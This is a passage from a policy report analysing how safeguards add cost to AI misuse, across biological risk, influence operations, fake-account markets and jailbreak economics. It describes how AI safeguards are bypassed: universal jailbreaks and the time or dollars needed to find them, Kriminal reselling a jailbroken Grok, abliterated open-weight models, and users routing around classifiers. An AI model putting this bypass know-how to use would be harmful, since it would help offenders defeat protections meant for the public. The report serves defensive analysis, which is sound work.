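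|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% |

Cutting the risk from 63% to 18% is a large improvement, but 18% is still unsafe. Reducing it to 1% would require 99 of the 100 people to give up, or each of the 20 who persist to become twenty times less likely to succeed.

Those figures also depend on the people who give up being as dangerous as the people who persist. Suppose they differ as in the fraud example, and the 80 who leave had a 0.125% chance each while the 20 who stay have 4.5%. The risk then falls only from 64% to 60%, so a barrier that mainly discourages the least capable people can turn most people away while barely reducing the risk.

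Friction may still delay harm. If each person has a 1% chance of succeeding per year, the risk that at least one succeeds reaches 63% after one year with 100 people and after five years with 20. The extra four years are valuable if governments and laboratories use them to prepare vaccines or other defences, but the risk keeps accumulating.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could judge whether its safeguards add enough time and effort to misuse. A red team, people paid by the developer to attack its safeguards, records how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer adds the time a real offender would lose to account bans. Experts then estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how their chance of success rises with the time they spend. If getting past the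 safeguards takes 40 days, for example, someone prepared to spend 60 has only 20 left for the attack itself. The developer uses these estimates to calculate how much expected harm the model adds and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

This method weighs each person's chance of success as well as their willingness to continue, so it avoids the mistake of counting offenders. It also accounts for novices who buy help, because the developer would buy up black-market bypasses whenever the price fell to what a novice might pay. But Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so their example depends on the developer showing separately that the model creates no comparable risk by helping anyone else.

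Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer be sure this is true of its current models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but that even a modest gain could matter more when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to exploit it.

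Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how such users responded to safeguards in one case. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude, and banned the accounts. The operator was back within days, and the platform used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same work could help develop vaccines. But someone who did intend harm could have used the same platform.

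In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest, which the company judged to have provided mainly clerical help. The researcher persisted, but the safeguard limited what they could achieve. In the table, this appears as a lower chance of success for each person rather than fewer people. The safeguard works only until another provider or an open-weight model offers stronger help.

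Making misuse harder can therefore be enough against lone novices, provided that it takes more effort than almost any of them would put in. They also have to grow and handle a pathogen, which a chatbot can't do for them. An organised programme that pays scientists for years of work will not stop because of a few more weeks' delay, so the aim there has to be to prevent it from getting the capability.

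Anthropic similarly thinks its most advanced biological capabilities can be safely offered only through programmes for trusted users. Vetting would exclude many people whom friction only delays, but it is weakest against insiders, who already have the right credentials. Some insiders may not know what they are working on. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

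## Where in a disinformation campaign added cost matters most

A determined group can replace one chatbot with another in an afternoon. It also needs social media accounts, a way to reach readers, and the readers' attention. Some of these are much harder to replace than text. A safeguard's effect therefore depends on which input it makes more costly and by how much.

A bottleneck is an input that limits a whole campaign. Suppose an influence operation can write 20,000 comments a day but has only 500 fake accounts, and each can post ten comments a day before the platform flags it. The operation can then post only 5,000 comments a day. A safeguard that halved the writing would still leave twice as many comments as the accounts can post, so readers would see no difference. Removing half the accounts would cut the campaign to 2,500 comments a day.

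The same reasoning applies to prices. If each posted comment costs one cent for the text and ten cents for the account, doubling the price of text raises the total by 9%, while doubling the price of accounts raises it by 91%. But a price can rise that far only if the operation has no good substitute, as Musser's cost model showed for hosted and open-weight models. Bottlenecks also change, because an operation that gets cheap text from a model will soon run short of something else.

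### How spam sellers depended on three banks

Email spam is an unusually well-measured example. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced everything a spammer needed to turn an email into a sale. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, identified the businesses behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. One Viagra advertisement led to a site that used a web address registered in Russia, a server in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

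For each of these services, Levchenko and colleagues asked how hard it would be to shut down and how much the loss would hurt the business. They counted the cost of a replacement and the sales lost while the seller looked for one.

Spammers could easily replace their suppliers of web addresses and server space, so neither service was a bottleneck. A single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but there were about 900 accredited registrars, an address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and spammers had shown that they could switch quickly. Server space was even easier to replace, with thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers to choose from.

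Card payment services were harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Thousands of other banks existed, but few would knowingly take such customers, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Even middlemen who offered quicker accounts needed at least five days. A shop that sold $10,000 worth of pills a day would lose $50,000 in sales over that time, while a new web address cost a dollar. Many of the sellers were still using the same banks four months later.

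Spam sellers also had little room to absorb extra costs. Slides by Savage (2013), one of the researchers, put profit at about 16% of revenue, so a rise of about a fifth in total costs would have wiped it out.

Levchenko and colleagues estimated the effect of closing the bank accounts but did not close any. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that much spam sold nothing directly. Influence operations don't sell anything to their readers either, so they have no card payments to block.

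### The stages of an influence operation

An influence operation can be divided into five stages, and different organisations control the safeguards at each one.

| Stage | What the operation needs | Safeguards | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Targets, themes, a schedule | Refusals, monitoring | AI providers |
| Content | Posts, articles, images | Refusals, classifiers, rate limits, bans | AI providers |
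| Accounts | Profiles that pass checks and stay open | Phone and ID checks, SIM card rules, removals | Platforms, phone companies, governments |
| Distribution | Followers, recommendations, press coverage | Limits on automated posting, ranking rules, checks on contributors | Platforms, editors |
| Audience | People who notice and believe | Labels, corrections | Platforms, journalists |

AI providers have the most influence over the first two stages, but only when the operation uses a hosted model. At the last stage, labels and corrections mostly build resilience rather than add friction.

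Planning is a poor place to add cost because an operation does it rarely and it requires little text. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. If Claude had refused, their staff could have written it themselves in a few more days. When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the campaign went ahead anyway.

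Producing content takes more work, and AI has made a measurable difference. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted generative AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* identifies the site as DCWeekly.org and reports that the researchers examined nearly 23,000 of its articles and that its output doubled. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, people found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

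The increase suggests writing had limited how much the site published. But this was one site compared with itself over time, so other changes, such as extra staff or money, may have contributed. The survey also gave people the articles to read, whereas a real campaign has to find its own readers, and doubling the number of articles won't double the effect if the same few people see them.

An operation without a language model can also steal its text. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that Russian operators promoted, and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts advertising the site. A reputation was harder to copy, so they used the names of real experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports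 that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it.

### The price of a fake account

Opening an account on a large platform usually requires a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Sellers offer this verification as a service, so the barrier has a measurable price.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes a ten-month study of this market. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and, with Google's help, analysed a random sample of 300,000. In the team's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), a thousand ordinary email accounts cost $5 from Mail.ru and $8 from Yahoo. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much, which would put the price of one at between 5 and 80 cents. People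 charged only 70 cents per thousand to solve the puzzles meant to keep out bots, so the phone check was a much more expensive obstacle. But sellers reduced its cost by relying heavily on free internet phone services.

More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, chose the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at any one time to calculate prices. The index covers more than 500 platforms in every country and also records how many verifications each seller has in stock. The accompanying paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, analyses a year of data to July 2025.

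| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy them. Prices also differ by platform. The worldwide average is 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

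These are advertised prices, and some of the codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At the American average of 26 cents, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of each working account to $1.24. A platform can therefore make fake accounts several times more expensive by rejecting virtual numbers, even if the advertised price stays the same.

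The cost per post also depends on how long an account survives. If a working account costs *A* and posts *k* times before the platform removes it, the account adds *A*/*k* to the cost of each post.

| Price of the account | 100 posts before removal | 10 posts | 1 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (X, average) | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| $4.93 (Japan, average) | 5 cents | 49 cents | $4.93 |

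By comparison, a usable post costs about 9 cents with an unmonitored hosted model and 36 cents with a human writer, according to Musser's figures. A ten-cent account that lasts for a hundred posts adds only a tenth of a cent to each. If the platform removes the account after one post, it costs about as much as the model's text, and an account at the Japanese price would cost far more. Higher prices or faster removals can each make accounts a bottleneck, and their effects multiply when combined.

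The formula covers only newly opened accounts. Platforms removed almost 200 accounts from the campaign against Takaichi in its first few days. Verifying replacements for all of them would have cost about $20 at the average price for X, but an account with followers and a believable history takes much longer to replace.

### When a local number matters

On Facebook and Instagram, an operation can register an account with a cheap phone number from one country and use it to post about another, so expensive numbers in Japan don't necessarily protect Japanese readers. WhatsApp and Telegram display the phone number, so a foreign one can reveal that the account isn't local.

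Prices before elections fit this explanation. The Cambridge team examined the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of fake accounts in the country concerned rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. It found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. The team suspects that influence operations increased demand. If so, sellers could not supply enough local numbers at the old price, as one would expect of a bottleneck. But the data cover only prices and stocks, not buyers' identities, and scammers or ordinary campaign teams may also have bought accounts.

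National rules can change which numbers are sold without making the market smaller. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain made SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for this purpose, illegal in April 2025. The Cambridge researchers suggest using the index to track the law's effects. They also want platforms to show where each account comes from, as X has begun to do. That would make local numbers more valuable on platforms where foreign numbers now work just as well, although many sellers also offer ways to disguise an account's origin.

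Crude manipulation was already very cheap before most operations used AI, because accounts were cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index cites research from 2022 in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At five euro cents each, those comments cost less than Musser's estimate for AI-assisted text alone, presumably because little effort went into writing them. A language model adds little to an operation that wants only higher numbers, but it adds more to one that needs real people to read and believe its comments.

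### Getting past editors

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that show how unevenly AI-written text contributes to disinformation. Russian operators ran one and Iranian operators ran the other, and both used organisations or people that appeared independent.

The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes its front organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their own original research. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, but they also had it write some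 fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

According to those reports, one of the campaign's greatest successes began with an email. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operators could have written the email without AI, but they needed a believable sender and a good idea of which story would cause offence.

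Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the campaign in Category 5 of a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had not previously disrupted an operation that reached that level. It also warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports are weak evidence of what they achieved.

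The Iranian campaign is a closer comparison because the same operators used ChatGPT for two kinds of content. They invented seven journalists, polished long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and wrote pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few views, likes or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

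A lack of text didn't limit the commenting, since ChatGPT could supply as many comments as the operators wanted. The articles did better because the outlets that ran them already had readers, but AI helped the operators get them accepted by editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to produce such authentic-sounding language. The shortage of good English had made it harder for these operators to reach readers.

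A model provider can do little about this by refusing requests, because editing an article about a war is ordinary work for a journalist. Editors can do more by verifying the identity of new contributors. This makes the operation harder at a point where it has few alternatives, since there are far fewer outlets with a large readership than chatbots or phone numbers. Not every outlet has such a check. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of the American news site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

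OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It found that those that got their material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The sample includes only operations that OpenAI caught, so it would miss a network of fake accounts that fooled everyone. The finding is therefore better evidence that press coverage helps an operation reach people than that fake accounts don't work.

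### Whether attention limits disinformation

Researchers disagree about how much cheap AI content matters. Sceptics argue that readers' attention is the main limit, because human writers, copied articles and genuine partisans already supply more propaganda than anyone could read. More of it, they argue, mostly competes for the same few readers. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operations produce more text and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

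Many cases support this view, including the campaign against Takaichi. Graphika found that some AI-assisted operations relied on mass-produced, provocative material and got minimal engagement. CyberScoop reported that Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that experimented with AI, built fake news outlets that real users on Meta's platforms hardly shared, although Meta considered it the most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017. Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, emails hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate its own fakes, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Even a debunking puts the fake in front of a large audience, so an operation with plenty of content but too few readers might well do this.

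The opposing argument is that these cases show an early use of AI, in which people had a model write posts and then published them much as before. In 2026, researchers argued in *Science* that swarms of AI personas could run a campaign with little human help. Each persona could keep a consistent identity, join a community, reply to its members and adjust to what worked, and together the personas could make a fringe opinion look popular.

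The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) points out that older bot farms needed a lot of labour, and that their repetitive behaviour helped platforms and researchers find them. If every account in an AI swarm writes differently and reacts to other people, the accounts may survive longer. In the formula above, AI would not reduce *A*, because a model can't make a SIM card cheaper, but it could raise *k*. It could also reduce the wages of the people who run the accounts, which the formula leaves out.

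There are early signs of this. The University of Cambridge cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators who complained about American data centres also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Cheaper labour may also bring in new competitors. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

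AI may also create new routes to an audience. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that propagandists use AI to manipulate the algorithms that determine what people see, and that chatbots occasionally link to material from foreign influence operations in their answers. A chatbot can then direct someone who wasn't looking for propaganda to a page that no one would otherwise have found. The volume of content matters again if publishing more pages makes a chatbot more likely to use one of them.

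Neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter. The sceptics can point to dozens of operations with tiny audiences, but these are mostly the ones investigators noticed. The swarm argument is about what the technology could do, and the known examples are better evidence of automation than of influence. View counts wouldn't fully settle it either, because someone who sees twenty accounts agree under a popular post may come away with a false idea of public opinion even if each comment has few likes. But people have to see the comments first, so the swarm must either join an existing conversation or be promoted by a recommendation algorithm.

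The two sides may also have different uses of AI in mind. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. Much of this propaganda may come from people who already have an audience and don't hide who they are. These people already have accounts and distribution, so checks designed to catch fake accounts add almost no cost for them.

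### Where to add the cost

If attention is the bottleneck, refusals and rate limits on text generation will do little to reduce the harm from influence operations. Protecting the routes to a large audience would reduce it more. Editors can verify contributors, platforms can keep new and unproven accounts out of recommendations, and newsrooms can check whether an organisation's listed experts have heard of it. These measures require action from a limited number of gatekeepers, much as the spam study identified three banks to target instead of thousands of hosting companies. They also apply whichever model produced the text.

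If AI personas are loosening the limits on accounts and distribution, the cost of opening and keeping an account becomes more important. Platforms could reject virtual phone numbers and remove accounts that act together, since the wording of individual posts will reveal less. It would help if all platforms did this. Bluesky suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts, but researchers said that X had taken minimal action, so the campaign could continue there.

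Safeguards on hosted models would also matter more against a swarm than against an operator who has already generated the posts. A persona that replies to people needs the model every day, so it stops replying mid-conversation if the provider closes the account behind it. An operator with a thousand finished comments can still publish them all after losing access. Safeguards on hosted models lose this advantage if the swarm runs on an open-weight model, but checks by the platforms where the swarm posts don't depend on where its model runs.

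Chatbots that repeat propaganda are a separate case because the AI provider controls the distribution. It can check which sources its model uses and exclude known propaganda fronts, even if another company's model wrote their pages.

Monitoring can be valuable even at a stage where friction is not. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT largely for office work, and a refusal to write their progress reports would hardly have slowed them down. But those reports described the fake persona who controlled the Social Research Center, the local staff and the email to the Peruvian schools. Linvill noted that using ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped to get the operators caught. OpenAI passed information about both campaigns to the authorities and published an account from which editors in Latin America could learn which research centre to distrust. If ChatGPT had refused the work, the operators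 might have written their reports by hand, and OpenAI might never have learned about the centre.

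## How barriers wear down

When a platform starts rejecting virtual phone numbers, fake accounts become more expensive, but sellers then have a reason to look for numbers that pass. Most barriers wear down in similar ways. Offenders learn how a safeguard works and tell each other, sellers offer ready-made bypasses to people who couldn't find them on their own, and substitutes improve, as open-weight models have. Defenders can make misuse harder again by closing the bypass or blocking the sellers, but without this maintenance, a safeguard that works well in its first month may do little by its sixth.

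### A barrier's useful life

A barrier's useful life is how long it makes misuse meaningfully harder. What counts as meaningful varies, so any figure for useful life needs a threshold. This could be, for example, the point at which half the added difficulty has gone, or the point at which harm returns to the level expected without the barrier.

Suppose a safeguard initially adds $100 to the cost of a job, and this added cost falls by a fifth each month. With a threshold of $50, its useful life is just over three months. The safeguard is a one-off measure if the developer does nothing more, and a maintained one if the developer restores the full $100 every three months by closing the known bypasses.

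The last column of the table adds a substitute, the offender's next-best alternative. At launch, it costs $80 more than the original method did, and it gets $5 cheaper each month.

| Months since launch | One-off | Renewed every three months | Renewed, but a substitute gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| 2 | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| 5 | $33 | $64 | $55 |
| 8 | $17 | $64 | $40 |
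| 11 | $9 | $64 | $25 |

The one-off measure adds an average of $39 in the first year and $3 in the second, while the renewed one adds an average of $81 in each year. Renewal can't maintain the barrier in the last column, because the substitute sets the limit from the first renewal onwards and a developer has little control over the price of somebody else's model.

Real decay is less regular than this. One published bypass can remove most of the cost overnight.

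### Methamphetamine after 1995

In mid-1995 the US government clamped down on suppliers of ephedrine, a key ingredient of methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects in *The War on Drugs*. They used data from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

The price of the drug tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime showed no sign of a substantial fall. The price then returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests took about eighteen months to return to near their old levels.

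How long the crackdown worked therefore depends on the measure. Its effect on price had ended after four months, but hospitals were still seeing fewer cases than before it began, possibly because the drug was still weak.

State governments later restricted the cold medicines from which small laboratories extracted the same kind of ingredient. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used differences in when states acted to estimate that the rules cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law, which required a prescription, and found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. They thought use was unlikely to change much, because production could move out of state.

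These laws remained a barrier to small local producers, but users had another source. Midgette and Reuter (2024) describe a similar problem with synthetic drugs in general, whose makers can choose from many substitute ingredients.

### Police action against booters

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Many attacks target people playing online games, and the police believe most customers are minors. Booters are a useful comparison for AI misuse because they also let unskilled people rent a capability, and because researchers can count the attacks week by week.

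In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of data from decoy machines that attackers tried to recruit, along with the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled the expected number of attacks each week from the season and the long-term trend, then looked for periods when the actual number was well below it. Several of those periods began at or soon after a police action or a related event.

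| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

There was no control group, so other events may explain some of the declines. But the differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, probably in revenge.

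Removing Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, had a briefer effect than closing a forum section where customers compared services, which made every booter harder to find. The December 2018 operation also affected more than one seller, removing two of the three main booters. The number of attacks that booters reported began growing again the following March, when one of the two returned under a similar name.

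Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger campaign. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five of them came back, typically within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, typically within 42 hours.

The operators had learned from the first seizure. The time they typically needed to get a site running after registering a new address fell from eight hours after the first seizure to two hours after the second. They also relied less on American companies to register their addresses by then.

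Customers were slower to return. The revived sites had 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and 23 of the operators from the first wave never reopened. Yet the total number of attacks, which had fallen by 20 to 40%, recovered within about six weeks. Small new booters seem to have met the demand. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. The second wave had no significant effect on the number of attacks.

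The first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40% for six weeks, or 2 to 5% of all attacks over a year, though someone who looked only at the seized sites would have concluded that it was a lasting success. Even those figures may overstate the effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. Recovery times like these are rough estimates. Vu and colleagues put the effect of the 2018 operation at about six weeks, while the earlier study, which four of them had worked on, put it at ten.

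The failure of the second wave suggests that repeating a measure does not always restore its effect. The first wave may have driven out the less committed operators and left those who were ready for the next one. Even if every wave kept attacks down for six weeks, as the first did, police would need about nine waves a year.

### How long AI safeguards hold

The best measurements of how much effort it takes to bypass AI safeguards are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal bypass for each system, one that works for many different harmful requests, and tested it on questions about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The experts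 also found a universal bypass for every other system they had tested.

Barriers can also get stronger. In this comparison, the barrier became much stronger from one release to the next because developers added layers of protection and fixed weaknesses faster. In the institute's data, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, and the effort a company put into its defences appeared to matter most.

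Developers have put that effort into some areas and not others. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to get past, and those from others about five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to get past than hosted ones. The seven-hour figure therefore can't be applied to scams or fake comments, which developers defend against less heavily.

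These times are for finding a bypass once. Over a longer period, the effort also depends on how long each bypass keeps working. If a bypass takes *h* hours to find and lasts for *L* weeks, staying ahead of the safeguard takes an average of *h*/*L* hours a week. An expert who needs seven hours to find a bypass that lasts a year spends an average of eight minutes a week. If the developer closes each bypass after a week, the expert spends seven hours a week, and if the developer closes each one after a day, finding new ones becomes a full-time job. When a bypass takes only ten minutes to find, replacing it takes about 70 minutes a week even if the developer closes it daily.

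A developer can therefore raise the cost by making bypasses harder to find or by closing them sooner. Users of cybercrime forums complained that bypasses usually stopped working within a week, which suggests that some developers were doing both. For a downloaded open-weight model, *L* has no limit and the weekly cost shrinks towards zero.

Sharing a bypass also reduces the time each person spends on it. If a hundred people use the same bypass, and it took seven hours to develop, the work averages about four minutes per person. Wider use also makes the developer more likely to notice the bypass.

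More recent tests estimate the cost of bypassing safeguards in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The amounts differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to bypass. An attacker who can use any of the four will start with the cheapest, so the $14,000 matters only to someone who needs one of the two best-defended models.

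Those two are not necessarily secure either. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal bypass that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues also see some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming easier relative to building and maintaining them. One of their main examples is planting harmful documents in a model's training data, which is a different problem from a customer trying to get past a refusal.

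### The market in unrestricted access

People who can't find a bypass can pay someone who has. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, from ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, examines Kriminal, a service that advertises an AI with no filters. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) covered the research when it came out on 19 August.

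| Tier | Price a month | Messages a month | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Kriminal has no model of its own, though it tells buyers it does. It mainly resells answers from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after getting past Grok's safeguards.

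Its customers get past Grok's safeguards, but they pay extra to do so. If the person who wants a thousand fake comments can use three-quarters of the model's outputs, and each message produces one comment, the job needs about 1,333 messages, which fits within the $99 tier. Reviewing the outputs takes $81 worth of time, bringing the total to $180. That is $86 more than Musser's figures give for an unmonitored hosted model at the ordinary price, but about half the $365 it would cost to write the comments by hand.

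Kriminal is therefore now this person's next-best option. When the only fallback was writing by hand, safeguards on another hosted model could raise the cost of the job by up to about $270. Now they can raise it by only $86 before the person is better off subscribing to Kriminal. A large propaganda operation would gain much less from Kriminal, because it limits messages and an open-weight model is cheaper in bulk.

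Buyers also have to trust the seller. According to Rapid7 (2026), the creator of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, shut it down in August 2023, and copycats have since used the name to sell their own tools. Few of sellers' claims about such tools have independent support. Buying one also means telling a criminal what you are planning, and a customer who gets a useless product can hardly complain to the police.

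Their requests also pass through legitimate companies. ThreatDown points out that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the operation. But if xAI closed the bypass Kriminal depends on, every customer who relied on Grok would be affected at once, at least until Kriminal found another bypass or switched models. A provider's safeguards can therefore make misuse harder even for people who never open an account with it.

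Kriminal appears to be a small business. Its homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate such numbers, so actual use may be lower.

### Free models without safeguards

Anyone with suitable hardware can avoid the fee by running a model whose safeguards have been removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labeled as such in July. The number probably comes from ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), which counted 6,644 after merging duplicates among 15,865 uploads. They had 22 million downloads in 30 days.

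ThreatDown searched for labels such as "uncensored" and did not test the models, so some may still refuse requests. The number of downloads is also not the number of users, because one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly. Many users presumably have legal reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. The figures show that such models are easy to get, but they don't measure how much crime the models cause.

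Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into computers. In early October it removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for offensive hacking. The uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, so the removal did little to hinder anyone who could search for another copy.

GLM-5.3's refusals lasted a few weeks at most for anyone willing to pay for a version without them. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a start-up called Abliteration that launched such a version at the end of August, within weeks of the original's release. A subscription costs $20 a month, according to Mills (2026), *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*. The company presents the model as a tool for security testing and says it still won't write sexual material about children or encourage self-harm.

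Some people pay for criminal AI services even though free models are available. ThreatDown puts the price of GhostGPT, another such service, at about $50 a week. Some buyers probably can't run a free model, or want better answers than it gives. The fee also covers computing and the seller's profit, so it is only a loose guide to how much friction remains. If free models become easier to run, sellers will have to offer something better or charge less.

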